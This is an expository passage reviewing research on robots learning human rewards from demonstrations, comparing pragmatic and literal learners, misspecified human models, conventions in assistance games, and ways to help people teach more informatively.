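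The theorem requires more of the robot, because R₁ has to be the best response to the way this particular person teaches. The simulated robot arms of Caselles-Dupré and colleagues show what can happen when it isn't. Their pragmatic learner has no model of the teacher, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. With 100 demonstrations per goal, the ranking was reversed. A pragmatic learner with a naive teacher identified the goal 61 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for a literal learner with a pedagogical teacher. With 500 demonstrations or more, the literal learner with the pedagogical teacher did better.

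A designer also can't use the ranking alone to decide which robot to build, because it compares a literal robot watching a teacher with a pragmatic robot watching a non-teacher, but the designer chooses only the robot. In the grass example, the pragmatic robot earns 0.5 more than the literal one if the person teaches and 0.25 less if they don't, so it is better on average if more than a third of people teach. The threshold would differ in other games. The theorem guarantees that the literal robot's worst case is at least as good as the pragmatic robot's, which matters to a designer who has no idea how people will behave.

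### Testing the robots on real demonstrations

The case for a pragmatic robot therefore depends on how many people teach and how closely they match its model. Milli and Dragan tested this on the coloured-tile demonstrations from both groups in *Showing versus Doing*. Each robot started by treating the eight possible reward functions as equally likely, watched a demonstration, and guessed the most probable one. The pragmatic robot used a model of teaching that Ho and colleagues had developed for this game, with the settings that best matched people's demonstrations, so it had a better chance of guessing correctly than most robots would.

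As the theorem predicts, a pragmatic robot watching people who were only doing the task was significantly less accurate than a literal robot watching people who were teaching. When both robots watched people who were teaching, the literal robot was slightly more accurate, but the difference wasn't significant and may be due to chance. The reason to accept a pragmatic robot's lower accuracy with people who aren't teaching is that it should be more accurate with people who are, and this experiment didn't show that advantage.

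The pragmatic robot did have the advantage when Milli and Dragan replaced the people with simulated teachers who followed the model exactly. So the robot's trouble with real people came from some difference between them and the simulated teachers.

Milli and Dragan first suspected that some of the people in the teaching group weren't teaching. They checked which model fitted each person better. The literal model was the better fit for 89.7 per cent of the people who were only doing the task, but the pedagogic model was the better fit for only 70.0 per cent of those who were supposed to be teaching. When they simulated a group in which 70 per cent taught and the rest just did the task, the pragmatic robot's accuracy fell to 90 per cent, while the literal robot's hardly changed.

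People might also switch between teaching and doing. Milli and Dragan modelled this with a number α, the probability that any given move comes from the pedagogic model. The best-fitting value for the whole teaching group was 0.5. Even α = 0.01 or α = 0.99 fitted far better than either pure model, probably because each pure model assigns a probability near zero to some of the moves people make, and mixing in a little of the other model is enough to correct this. The best-fitting values for individuals tended to fall into two clusters, so people differed a good deal in how much they taught. The pragmatic robot was 97 per cent accurate with simulated people who all had α = 0.5, but its accuracy again fell to 90 per cent when the simulation used each person's own value.

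This explains only part of the shortfall. The pragmatic robot would still have beaten the literal one after losing ten percentage points, but with real people it didn't. People must also depart from the model in some other way that hurts the pragmatic robot more, but Milli and Dragan could not identify it. They also tried giving the robot the mixture model, which predicts people's moves much better than the pedagogic model alone, but the robot's accuracy did not improve.

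### Better predictions, worse inferences

It sounds odd that a better model of people wouldn't help a robot learn from them. Milli and Dragan show with nine observations that it can even do harm. Picture people who want one of two goals, A or B, and who can take one of three routes. Two models try to describe them:

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who want A (3 observed) | 2 | 1 | 0 |
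| People who want B (6 observed) | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Model 1, if the goal is A | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Model 1, if the goal is B | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Model 2, if the goal is A | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Model 2, if the goal is B | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

The *predictive likelihood* of a model is the probability it gives to the nine routes when the goals are known. This is (2/3)⁶(1/3)³, or about 0.0033, for model 1 and (2/3)⁴(1/3)⁵, or about 0.0008, for model 2. Model 1's likelihood is four times as high, and its probabilities match the observed proportions exactly.

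The robot has the opposite problem, because it sees the routes and has to work out the goals. The *inferential likelihood* is the probability it gives to the nine true goals after applying Bayes' rule, starting from equal belief in A and B. Under both models, going left proves that the goal is A and going right proves that it is B, so only the three middle routes matter. Model 1 gives each goal a probability of one half after a middle route, for a total of (1/2)³ = 1/8. Model 2 gives B two thirds and A one third. One of the three people wanted A and two wanted B, so the total is 1/3 × (2/3)² = 4/27, or about 0.148, which beats 0.125. (The paper prints an exponent of 3 where there should be a 2. The printed figure would be below 1/8 and would contradict the claim.)

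Model 2 badly underestimates how often people who want B go right, but that costs the robot nothing, since nobody who wants A goes there. Bayes' rule makes the general relationship precise:

predictive likelihood × prior probability of the goals = inferential likelihood × probability of the routes,

where the last term is what the model predicts without knowing anyone's goal. A model can therefore score well on prediction just by knowing which routes are popular, even if it is poor at telling people's goals apart.

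However, the example relies on a mistaken prior, since the robot treats the goals as equally likely although twice as many of the people want B as want A. With a prior of one third for A and two thirds for B, model 1 would score 4/27, or about 0.148, and model 2 would score 16/125, or 0.128. In the tile game, everyone played all eight reward functions equally often, so the robot's prior was correct and something else must have gone wrong. Even with the right prior, one imperfect model can predict better than another but infer worse, and any model of people is imperfect.

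### How accurate does the model have to be?

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, looked for a guarantee that improving the human model improves the estimate of θ. They first showed that, for any task with continuous actions, a person's behaviour could be as close as you like to the robot's model in every state and still mislead the robot. When the robot learns from this person's most likely actions, the squared error in its estimate is more than half the largest possible. They constructed this person by changing the probabilities of exactly the actions that appear in the demonstrations, and they consider such a mismatch unlikely in practice.

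Their second result is more hopeful. Suppose that both the person's behaviour and the robot's model are strongly log-concave in θ, which roughly means that once an action has become less attractive as a weight rises, it can't become attractive again. Then

expected squared error in θ ≤ (2/c) × average KL divergence between the person and the model.

The average is over the states the person visits, and c is larger when the probabilities respond more sharply to θ. A small error in the model then leads, on average, to a small error in the estimate. The result also held in tests on grids and in the Lunar Lander game, with simulated biases and with demonstrations from real people.

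This doesn't contradict Milli and Dragan. The bound limits how large the error can be, so a better model lowers that limit but may not reduce the error. The bound also assumes weights that vary continuously, whereas the tile game has eight separate reward functions. Hong and colleagues analyse two biases in detail, wrong beliefs about how the world works and a distorted discount factor, and neither involves an attempt to teach.

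A literal robot also has a model of the human, which can be wrong too. When Chan and colleagues gave a robot the standard Boltzmann-rational model instead of the correct model of each simulated person's bias, the harm to the robot's reward learning was far larger than any difference the biases themselves made. For example, a short-sighted person who sees only a nearby reward will settle for it. The robot concludes that the distant reward can't be much better, when the person never considered it.

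Some errors are much worse than others. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) studies robots that are wrong about which options a person had. In the extreme case, the robot mistakes the person's best available option for the worst possible one and learns the opposite of what they want. The paper suggests that designers who can't avoid errors should favor the less harmful kinds. Milli and Dragan make the same argument for literal robots.

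### Mismatched cooks

The simulated kitchen of Malik and colleagues gives a more favourable picture of pragmatic robots. They paired four kinds of human with four kinds of robot, using three ingredients and four recipes, and recorded how often each pair made the right meal. "Noisy" here means Boltzmann-rational:

| Human | Pragmatic robot, expects rational human | Pragmatic robot, expects noisy human | Literal robot, expects rational human | Literal robot, expects noisy human | Average |
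|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedagogic, rational | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.94 |
| Pedagogic, noisy | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.75 | 0.91 |
| Literal, rational | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| Literal, noisy | 0.36 | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.48 | 0.41 |

Success rates varied far more with the type of human than with the type of robot. Pedagogic humans succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time on average, even when they were noisy, while literal humans fell from 70 to 41 per cent when noise was added. Three of the four robots averaged about 76 per cent across all the humans, and the literal robot that expected noise averaged 66 per cent.

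The noisy pairs follow Milli and Dragan's ranking. When the robot also expects noise, the success rates are 0.97 for a pedagogic human with a pragmatic robot, 0.75 for a pedagogic human with a literal robot, 0.48 when both are literal, and 0.41 for a literal human with a pragmatic robot. The ranking could have failed here, because the pedagogic human in the kitchen plans for a pragmatic robot and might have done badly with a literal one. The rational pairs break the ranking in one place, since a rational literal human did slightly better with a pragmatic robot (0.74) than with the literal robot built for them (0.70). A true best response to the literal human would do at least as well as any other robot, so the difference must come from random variation or inexact planning.

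When humans are noisy, replacing the literal robot that expects noise with the pragmatic robot gains 22 percentage points if the person teaches and loses 7 or 8 if the person doesn't. The pragmatic robot is therefore the better choice if more than about a quarter of people teach. In the tile experiment, most of the teaching group seemed to teach, so based on these numbers a pragmatic robot should have done much better than a literal one.

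The kitchen experiment doesn't test the problem that Milli and Dragan found, because its pedagogic humans teach exactly as the theory says. In a follow-up, Malik and colleagues made the humans less predictable by using five levels of rationality and giving half of the simulated people a habit of waiting. Waiting is one of the signals that a pedagogic human uses in this game, so the habit could easily have confused the robot. Pedagogic humans were still much more successful than literal ones, but adding a habit to a perfect strategy is a milder test than pairing the robot with a person who has never seen the strategy.

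### Real teachers and a short list of choices

At least one study found that teaching by real people can help a robot that expects to be taught. In *Iterative Teacher-Aware Learning*, Yuan, Zhou and colleagues (2021) asked people to teach a simulated learner the rewards on a 5-by-5 map with good, bad and neutral tiles. At each step, the person saw the learner's current estimate of the rewards and ten arrows, each showing the right move from one tile, and picked the arrow they thought would help most.

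A naive learner adjusts its weights to fit the chosen arrow. The teacher-aware learner does this too, then compares the chosen arrow with the ones the person passed over and moves its weights further in the direction that would explain the choice. Each person taught both learners. On all five maps, the teacher-aware learner ended up significantly closer to the true weights than the naive learner and collected significantly more reward, even though it learned less from people than from a program that taught exactly as it expected.

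The task probably explains much of the difference from Milli and Dragan's result. Yuan and colleagues told people to choose the most helpful example, showed them what the learner believed, and gave them ten options that the learner also knew about. In the tile game, people had to plan a whole route without seeing any response, and nobody knows which other routes they considered. When Yuan and colleagues replaced the person with a program that picked arrows at random, the teacher-aware learner lost its advantage. They attribute the loss to over-interpretation, the same mistake the pragmatic robot makes about the pavement.

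Language models can make the same mistake. *When Contextual Inference Fails*, a 2026 paper, tested three models on incomplete instructions from a pragmatic speaker, who meant what the context suggested, and from a literal one, for whom that reading was often wrong. With the pragmatic speaker, the models chose the contextual reading 89 to 98 per cent of the time. With the literal speaker, even when feedback suggested that this reading was probably wrong, GPT still chose it 79 per cent of the time, Gemini 70 per cent and Claude 92 per cent. The task was to follow instructions, not to infer rewards, but the results suggest that models can keep looking for hidden meaning despite evidence against it.

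### Does a pragmatic robot leave people more control?

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply to Milli and Dragan. They argue that a pragmatic robot responds more to what people do, which gives people more control over the outcome even if the robot's model of them is wrong.

In the block-building game, a literal robot that initially gives the second shape less than a one-third chance finishes the L whatever the human does. A pragmatic robot that expects perfect rationality always finishes the second shape if the human places a block at the side, and always finishes the L if the human places it on top. It does this whether or not the human meant to teach.

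Lazarski and Fernández Fisac don't work out what happens to a literal human in this game, but their scoring makes it easy to do. The pair scores 2 for the right shape and 0 if one block is wrong. A literal human who wants the second shape always starts at the side, so the pragmatic robot builds it. One who wants the L starts in either place, and half the time the pragmatic robot mistakes this for a request for the second shape. If 20 per cent of people want the second shape, and the robot knows this, the average scores are:

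| | Pedagogic human | Literal human |
|---|---|---|
| Pragmatic robot | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| Literal robot | 1.6 | 1.6 |

The pragmatic robot gains 0.4 with people who teach and loses 0.4 with people who don't, so it is worth having only if more than half of people teach. If just 1 per cent of people want the second shape, it gains 0.02 with teachers and loses 0.97 with everyone else, so it is worth having only if nearly everyone teaches. People who want the L have the control that Lazarski and Fernández Fisac describe, but half of the literal people among them accidentally use it to ask for the wrong thing.

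The reply is stronger if the robot is wrong about what people want. Suppose the robot still gives the second shape a 20 per cent chance, but half of people want it. With literal humans, the literal robot builds an L for everyone and now scores 1.0 on average, while the pragmatic robot scores 1.5. Whenever more than a third of people want the second shape, the pragmatic robot does better even if nobody is teaching. Milli and Dragan's theorem doesn't cover this case, because a literal robot with the wrong prior is no longer the best response to a literal human.

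Control also helps people more when they know they have it. A user who learned to start every L on top would get the right shape every time, but Lazarski and Fernández Fisac didn't test whether people would learn this. Their guarantee only covers action-separable games and robots that treat people as perfectly rational. If a robot allowed for human mistakes, people would be less likely to mislead it by accident, but they would find it harder to correct.

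## Can a person and a robot reach a shared strategy without agreeing on it first?

People have more control over a pragmatic robot if they know how it interprets their actions, but a new user has had no chance to agree with it on what those actions mean. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found optimal pairs of policies by planning for both players at once. This assumes that someone can program the human as well as the robot, which they acknowledge is infeasible. They left open what they call the coordination problem of how two independent players arrive at policies that are best responses to each other.

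### Two buttons and two conventions

Fisac and colleagues give an example in which a person wants either a blue or a red object and can press a blue or a red button. The robot could take each button as a request for the object of the same colour, or for the object of the other colour. Either convention works perfectly if both players use it, and neither player gains by switching alone. If they use different conventions, the robot fetches the wrong object every time. With ten buttons and ten objects, 10! = 3,628,800 conventions would work perfectly.

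People often solve this kind of problem by choosing the option that stands out, which economists call a *focal point*. In this case, the convention with matching colours stands out. If both buttons were grey, people would have no basis for choosing a convention.

Players can sometimes derive a convention from the task. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac have each player start by imagining an expert who ignores the robot, which both can do without talking to each other. In their block-building game, this gives each position a meaning, because where a block goes affects the finished shape. But a button affects the outcome only through the robot's response, so an expert who ignored the robot would choose between buttons at random. A literal robot would then learn nothing from the press. A teacher facing that robot would have no reason to prefer either button, and further rounds of the same reasoning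 don't change this.

### Inferring how a person teaches

The robot could also start out unsure how the person teaches and learn this from their behaviour. Losey and O'Malley (2019), in *Enabling Robots to Infer how End-Users Teach and Learn through Human-Robot Interaction*, give the robot a joint belief over the reward parameters θ and the person's teaching strategy φ. After each human action a_H in state s, it updates this belief by Bayes' rule:

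b′(θ, φ) ∝ P(a_H | s, θ, φ) × b(θ, φ).

Each hypothesis is now a pair of one possible reward and one possible way of teaching. The robot calculates how likely a reward is by adding up the probabilities it assigns to all the pairs that include that reward.

In one example, a person teaches a robot to sort screws into short and long by pointing at a short one. Some people point at a screw close to θ, the length that separates short from long, and choose a screw of length u with probability proportional to exp(−½|θ − u|). Others pick any short screw at random and occasionally point at a long one by mistake, with weights of 0.9 for each short screw and 0.1 for each long one.

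Suppose there are ten screws, numbered by length, and the limit is either 4 or 8. The robot starts with equal belief in all four pairs. The person points at screw 4, then at screw 1:

| Limit | Strategy | Start | After screw 4 | After screw 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Near the limit | 25% | 42% | 21% |
| 8 | Near the limit | 25% | 6% | 0.4% |
| 4 | Random | 25% | 33% | 59% |
| 8 | Random | 25% | 19% | 19% |

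Someone who points near the limit is unlikely to choose screw 1, so the robot now gives a 78 per cent chance that the person is choosing at random. It is 80 per cent sure that the limit is 4, whereas a robot that assumed everyone pointed near the limit would be 98 per cent sure. If the person then points at screw 7, which is short only if the limit is 8, the first robot becomes 47 per cent sure that the limit is 8, and the second only 6 per cent sure.

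Losey and O'Malley simulated 100,000 users of this kind. The robot with a joint belief sorted more screws correctly than robots that assumed one strategy or the other. In one test, 90 per cent of users pointed near the limit, but the robot started by assuming that the two strategies were equally common. Over repeated interactions, it still eventually performed as well as a robot that was given each user's strategy.

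They then tried IRL on 8-by-8 grids with 4, 8 or 16 features. Each simulated person labelled every cell with a move, chosen with probability

P(a | s, θ, φ) ∝ exp(β[Q(s, a) + φ(R(s′) − R(s))]),

where s′ is the next cell. At φ = 0 this is the ordinary Boltzmann-rational person. A positive φ biases the person towards neighbouring cells with high rewards, and a negative φ towards cells with low ones. The program drew each person's φ at random between −1 and 1, and there were 100 people for each combination of three feature counts and three levels of rationality.

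The robot that inferred φ had lower regret than robots that assumed φ = −1 or φ = +1 in all nine combinations. It also estimated θ more accurately, except with 16 features and the noisiest people, where it was no better than the robot that assumed +1. It was significantly worse at identifying the person's strategy with 16 features than with 4 or 8.

The comparison omits the most obvious baseline, a robot that assumes φ = 0, which is both the standard model and the average among the simulated people. The two robots in the test made the most extreme assumptions available, so the advantage over an ordinary IRL robot could be much smaller.

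Losey and O'Malley also made people take some random actions, which the robot's model didn't include. As these became more common, the robot got worse at estimating φ, but its regret stayed close to that of a robot that knew φ. But random actions are a mild error because they don't consistently point towards the wrong reward. Real people can depart from a model in more systematic ways, and when Milli and Dragan gave their robot a mixture of literal and pedagogic models in the coloured-tile game, its accuracy didn't improve. Losey and O'Malley also assume that each person's strategy stays the same whatever the robot does. If the strategy does change, they suggest letting the robot gradually forget old evidence.

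A joint belief can't solve the button problem. Someone who wants the blue object and matches colours presses blue, and so does someone who wants the red object and uses the opposite convention. If the robot starts with equal belief in both conventions, it will still be undecided after a thousand presses. If it starts out 90 per cent sure that people match colours, the first press makes it 90 per cent sure of the object, and later presses add nothing. The robot needs another kind of evidence, or it has to tell the person which convention to use.

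### A robot that shows its own convention

Jonnavittula and Losey (2022), in *Communicating Robot Conventions through Shared Autonomy*, had the robot choose the convention and reveal it by moving. For example, a person uses a joystick to guide a robot arm towards a notepad beside a marker. Pushing straight towards the notepad is ambiguous because the marker is in nearly the same direction. The robot would take "up" to mean the notepad and "down" to mean the marker, but the person doesn't know this.

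The robot first guesses which object the person wants. It then picks the movement that would have made it most confident in that guess if the person had made that movement with the joystick. The movement also has to help with the task, so its reward can be at most ε below that of the best movement. At ε = 0 the robot only helps, and with a very large ε it only demonstrates. The person sees the arm swing upwards on its way to the notepad and may push the joystick up next time.

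When people learn the convention by trial and error, the average number of wrong inputs they make grows at least logarithmically with the number of interactions. Jonnavittula and Losey proved that their method is more efficient if people copy the robot. In their user study, it worked better than trial and error or written instructions, and people spent less time controlling the arm. But the robot has to guess the object before the person knows how to signal it, so a wrong guess could teach them the wrong movement.

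### Learning from rewards over many rounds

If the robot can see the reward after it acts, it can also learn what the person's signals mean. In the button game, one round would be enough. If the person presses blue and fetching the blue object earns zero reward, the person must be using the opposite convention.

Ananthakrishnan and colleagues study a general version of this, a repeated game with T rounds. In round t, only the person sees the preference θ⁽ᵗ⁾. The shared reward lies between 0 and 1. After each round, the assistant learns only the reward for its own response, while the person can work out the reward every other response would have produced.

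They measure success by *assistance regret*. For a fraction α between 0 and 1, it is

α × max Σ r(π_H, π_A; θ⁽ᵗ⁾) − Σ r(π_H⁽ᵗ⁾, π_A⁽ᵗ⁾; θ⁽ᵗ⁾),

where both sums run over all T rounds. The maximum is over all fixed pairs of strategies, so the first sum is what the best pair would have earned if it had played from the start. The second is what the players earned with the strategies they used in each round. Suppose the best pair would have earned 900 over 1,000 rounds, and the players earned 500. With α = 1, their assistance regret is 400. With α = 1 − 1/e, or about 0.63, it is 569 − 500 = 69.

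For α = 1 − 1/e, their algorithms guarantee that this regret grows no faster than T^(3/4), apart from logarithmic factors. The regret per round shrinks as 1/T^(1/4), so halving it takes 16 times as many rounds. If the players share a code from the start, the regret grows only as √T, and halving the regret per round takes only four times as many rounds. No algorithm can improve on √T, since even an assistant whose partner has only one possible action must learn by trial and error which response is best.

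The factor of 0.63, or about 1 − 1/e, comes from a different difficulty. In one example, the person wants one item from a long list and has k buttons, and the assistant can bring one of many trays, each holding several items. The pair earns 1 if the tray contains that item. The best plan is to assign the buttons to the k trays that together hold the most items. This is the maximum coverage problem, and guaranteeing more than 1 − 1/e of the best possible coverage is NP-hard. An efficient learning algorithm with a better factor would give a fast randomised way to solve such problems. That would mean RP = NP, which most computer scientists believe is false.

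### Why the person should change strategy rarely

If both players keep changing their strategies, each keeps adapting to a strategy the other has already abandoned. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues avoid this by giving the players different roles. The person runs a planner that chooses actions as if it controlled both players, then carries out the human half of the plan. The robot doesn't see the plan. It runs a separate learner for each human action, and each learner determines by trial and error which response to that action earns the most reward.

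When the person's plan changes, an action may take on a new meaning, and what the assistant has learned about it may be wrong. The planner is therefore designed to change its plan rarely, and the assistant's learners are designed to adapt quickly when it does. Apart from a small term for the chance of unusually many changes, Ananthakrishnan and colleagues proved that

assistance regret ≤ the planner's regret + the assistant's cost of keeping up.

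If we ignore constants and logarithms, the planner has regret √T over T rounds and changes its plan √T times. An assistant that has to keep up with p changes loses about √(T × p), which is T^(3/4) when p = √T. Over a million rounds, for example, the plan changes about 1,000 times, and the assistant loses about √(1,000,000 × 1,000) ≈ 32,000.

With a shared code, the person can announce each change instead. If both players have four actions, there are 4⁴ = 256 possible assistant strategies, and a sequence of four human actions can specify any of them. The person first plays a prearranged random sequence to show that a message is coming. For a million rounds, this sequence is 20 actions long, which keeps the chance of it appearing by accident below one in a million. Each change therefore takes 24 rounds to announce.

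The faster rate therefore depends on some agreement in advance, but the players only have to agree on a code and can work out the strategy later. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues leave open whether any method can reach √T without an agreed code.

### From repeated games to a few demonstrations

These guarantees are of little use when one person gives one robot a few demonstrations. The theorems don't state the constants in the bounds, but if they equal 1 and each player has four actions, the T^(3/4) bound guarantees nothing until the players have completed hundreds of billions of rounds, and the √T bound nothing until they have completed tens of millions. These are worst-case bounds, so the algorithms may do well much sooner, but Ananthakrishnan and colleagues report no experiments that test this.

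The assistant also sees the reward after every round, which a robot watching a demonstration on the grid never does. The person has to follow a planning algorithm whose running time grows with the number of possible preferences, and each added reward feature multiplies that number.

Each round in this game is a single exchange, and the preference may change from one round to the next. A person teaching a robot usually has one fixed set of preferences and shows it over many steps, a case Ananthakrishnan and colleagues leave for future work. They also assume that the players' actions don't affect the sequence of preferences. If an adversary could choose each preference in response to earlier rounds, then in some games with two human actions and three or more preferences, any pair of learners would lose at least a sixth of a point per round, however long they played. People do sometimes change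 what they want because of what a robot has just done, though not adversarially.

### When the robot commits first

A robot can avoid much of the coordination problem by announcing its policy before the person acts. The person then only has to find the best response to a known policy, without needing a theory of how the robot learns. *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Games* (Kleine Büning, George and Dimitrakakis, 2022) studies this arrangement over a series of episodes. In each episode, the robot commits to a policy, the person responds, and the robot uses the response to learn about their shared reward.

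Here the person tries to earn as much as they can in the current episode, like an expert demonstrator, rather than to teach. But the robot's policy changes the situation they face, so the robot can influence what their behaviour reveals. In the five-cell corridor, a person who walks to B leaves the robot with a mean estimate of −0.22 for A. Suppose the robot can lock the way to B in the next episode. If it does and the person walks to A, the robot learns that A is good, and its mean estimate rises to 0.33. The person didn't have to make a detour to teach the robot this, but with θ = (0.6, 0.9), they earned 3.30 in that episode instead of the 4.95 they could have earned at B.

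Kleine Büning and colleagues proved that if the robot could create any environment, at least one would let it identify the reward from a perfectly rational person's response, except for the reward's scale and an added constant. The robot can't choose this environment directly, because the right choice depends on the reward it is trying to learn. But it can use this result to check any guess about the reward in a single episode.

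In the simpler, practical algorithm, the robot finds a reward function that fits every response so far, commits to the policy that would be best if that reward were correct, and uses the person's response to rule out more rewards. The robot's average regret falls to zero if the person responds optimally and those responses can expose wrong guesses that lead to bad policies.

An imperfect person makes it harder to choose the robot's policy. Suppose the person can go straight to a prize worth 3, or enter a side room where the robot can help them get a prize worth 2. The person is Boltzmann-rational with β = 1. If the robot commits to helping in the side room, the person chooses the better prize 73 per cent of the time and earns 2.73 on average. If the robot commits to not helping, the side room is worth nothing, so the person chooses the better prize 95 per cent of the time and earns 2.86 on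 average. The robot should therefore commit to not helping, even though helping would be better once the person was in the room. Kleine Büning and colleagues proved that, because of conflicts like this, there may be no commitment that is best from every starting state, so they compute an approximate one.

They also don't assume the robot knows how rational the person is (β). The robot keeps a joint belief over the reward and β, much as Losey and O'Malley's robot does with the reward and the teaching strategy.

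In one experiment, a simulated person moves a cart around a 7-by-7 maze to collect three prizes. Only the person knows where the prizes are, and the robot can unlock two doors at each step. When the person was Boltzmann-rational and the robot saw only the path they took, the robot's regret fell over the episodes. It fell much further than the regret of a robot that kept watching the same person in the first maze, which the program had chosen at random. The results were similar in randomly generated tasks with 200 states. More demonstrations in one environment helped, but demonstrations in new environments helped more.

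The simulated people knew the robot's whole policy before they moved. This assumption is reasonable in a maze, where the robot can show a person a map of the doors it will open. A robot in someone's kitchen would have to explain what it would do in every situation, and the person would have to understand and believe the explanation.

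## Can people be helped to give more informative demonstrations?

Because their pragmatic robot had trouble with real people, Milli and Dragan suggested that designers could help people teach better instead of giving the robot a finer model of its teacher. They added that a simpler robot might even be preferable if people find it easier to teach. Their theorem supports this, since a literal robot never does worse with a better teacher, while a pragmatic robot relies on the person teaching the way it assumes. It is still unclear what kind of help works.

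### Advice from a teaching algorithm

Cakmak and Lopes tried to put the strategy of their teaching program into words. The program builds a lesson one demonstration at a time. For each demonstration, it picks the starting point whose optimal paths would rule out the most remaining values of θ on average, then samples some of those paths and shows the one that rules out the most. It stops when few values remain or no demonstration would rule out any more.

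As with Brown and Niekum's SCOT, choosing one demonstration at a time guarantees at least about 63 per cent of the best possible coverage, provided that each starting point has a single optimal path. (Cakmak and Lopes's printed inequality applies this factor to the share of values that remain, but the standard theorem they cite concerns the share ruled out.)

They then asked 80 people online to do the program's job. Each person taught one of four navigation tasks with three features. Clicking on a square of the map displayed an optimal path from it, so people couldn't make mistakes in the task itself and mainly had to decide where to start. Half of them were only asked to choose the most informative paths. The other half were also advised to show the robot every type of terrain and to start where several routes are good options, because a path reveals little when the alternatives are obviously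 bad. The wording was the same for all four tasks.

| Task | Optimal lessons, no advice | Optimal lessons, advice | Values of θ left, no advice | Values left, advice | Values left, program |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dark and light ground cost the same | 3 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 34% | 31% | 16% |
| Dark ground costs ten times as much | 0 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 54% | 30% | 0.06% |
| Two equally valuable targets | 2 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 23% | 11% | 3.5% |
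| One target worth twice the other | 0 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 39% | 24% | 2.7% |

Over all the tasks, the advice raised the number of optimal teachers from 5 in 40 to 17 in 40. With only ten people per group, the drop in remaining values was statistically significant for one task, the one with expensive dark ground. (The paper's text names a different task, but the reported statistics support the table.)

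Most people who read the advice still gave much less informative demonstrations than the program did. Some assumed that the longest path would teach the robot the most, and others started too close to the goal or gave too few demonstrations. Finding a close decision is harder than understanding that one is informative, because it requires comparing the total penalties of several routes. In the task where dark ground carried a high penalty, four people found the best starting square, and three more used paths through the junction where the robot has to choose between the short dark route and the long light one.

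Teaching was easier in this study than it is in CIRL because nobody had to give up reward to teach better. The study also measured how many values of θ remained possible, not how much reward the robot would lose. But general advice has an important advantage over a teaching algorithm because it doesn't depend on θ. Cakmak and Lopes's program needs the true θ to plan its lesson, as does the more recent one by Larian and colleagues, which also chooses the environments. Neither can be used to advise a person on what to demonstrate when only that person knows θ.

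### Finding the features that a person neglected

General advice can't take account of what a particular robot has failed to learn. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, have the robot work this out from the demonstrations and then ask for more. As in their *Asking Smarter Questions*, the person has a separate rationality coefficient for each feature:

P(τ | θ, β) ∝ exp(β₁θ₁φ₁(τ) + β₂θ₂φ₂(τ) + …).

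Suppose a person carrying a cup of coffee past a laptop is so busy keeping the cup upright that they ignore the laptop. The laptop's β is then zero, so the robot can't tell whether the person doesn't care about the laptop or just wasn't attending to it.

The robot looks for neglected features by measuring how much each one varies across demonstrations. For example, the distance between the cup and the laptop will vary more if the person ignores the laptop than if they take care to keep the cup away from it. The robot compares the variance it observes with the variance from simulated people who did or didn't attend to that feature. If it initially assigns both explanations equal probability, and the observed variance is nine times as likely from someone who ignored the laptop as from someone who paid attention to it, the robot then assigns a 90 per cent probability to the person having neglected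 the laptop.

This test can give the wrong answer when a feature stayed constant for some other reason. If the laptop stood in a far corner, every path might pass it at about the same distance, and the robot would wrongly infer that the person cared about that distance.

Once the robot has found a neglected feature, it names the feature and asks for demonstrations that focus on it. When interpreting the new demonstrations, it assumes a high β for the named feature and a low β for the others, and it assumes the reverse for the old ones.

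### Twelve people and a robot arm

Merker and colleagues tested this kind of request with 12 people, who physically guided a robot arm as it carried a mug across a table. The researchers told everyone that the mug should stay upright, close to the table, away from the laptop and away from people. Each person then responded to three kinds of request:

- **Unguided:** the robot just asked for a demonstration.
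- **Rollout:** the robot first carried the mug in the way its current reward estimate recommended.
- **Explanation:** the robot named the feature it was uncertain about and asked the person to focus on it.

Everyone gave three demonstrations per request for each of two neglected features, distance from people and distance from the laptop, for a total of 216. The researchers added each set to the same initial demonstrations, ran maximum-entropy IRL, and measured how much the true reward of the robot's chosen paths changed. On a scale where 1 is the difference in reward between the worst and best paths, the reward rose by 0.021 after explanations, but fell by 0.018 after unguided requests and by 0.016 after rollouts.

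The difference between explanations and the other requests is significant (p < .001), but it depends on how the robot interpreted the demonstrations. The researchers applied the special values of β only to demonstrations that followed an explanation. When they gave every feature the same β, the reward after explanations fell by 0.017, about as much as in the other conditions. When they used the special values in all three conditions, the remaining differences weren't significant. The experiment therefore gives little evidence that explanations made the demonstrations themselves more informative. Explanations helped mainly by giving the robot a good reason to think it knew what the person was trying to show.

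After an explanation, nearly everyone reported emphasising the feature the robot had named, whereas after a rollout people often misidentified the feature that needed attention. People also became less consistent about the other features after an explanation. This probably explains why the demonstrations were harmful when the robot gave every feature the same β, since it would have taken the inconsistency to mean that people didn't care about those features.

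Naming a feature also left some ambiguity. When the robot was uncertain about "distance to the laptop", some people kept the mug as far away as they could, while others demonstrated a safe working distance and kept it closer than they had without the explanation. On average, people kept the mug about the same distance from the laptop in all three conditions.

Explanations didn't significantly reduce people's workload, and people didn't clearly prefer them. Five chose explanations, five chose rollouts and two chose unguided requests. Those who liked rollouts said it was easier to correct a path they could see.

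The study leaves out two difficulties that a real robot would face. The researchers supplied the correct feature for every explanation, so the robot never directed anyone to the wrong one. They also reminded people of all four aims before each condition, so the study can't show how much an explanation helps someone who has forgotten about the laptop.

### Correcting the teacher's picture of the robot

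People also waste demonstrations on things the robot already knows. In *What Do You Think I Think?* (Callaghan, Simmons and Admoni, 2026), people taught a virtual learner a rule for sorting cards, such as red cards in one bin and blue cards in the other. A teacher may keep sorting red and blue cards without ruling out a rule about shape. One version of the learner estimated what the teacher thought it believed. When it detected a mistake, it might reply that the teacher seemed to be teaching a rule about colour, but that shape was still possible.

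Among the 30 people whose data the researchers analysed, this learner received significantly more informative cards than learners that stated only their own uncertainty. The comparison is fairly demanding because the other learners could also make two statements at a time. But the task had a single correct rule and no rewards, so the result shows only that this kind of feedback can improve teaching.

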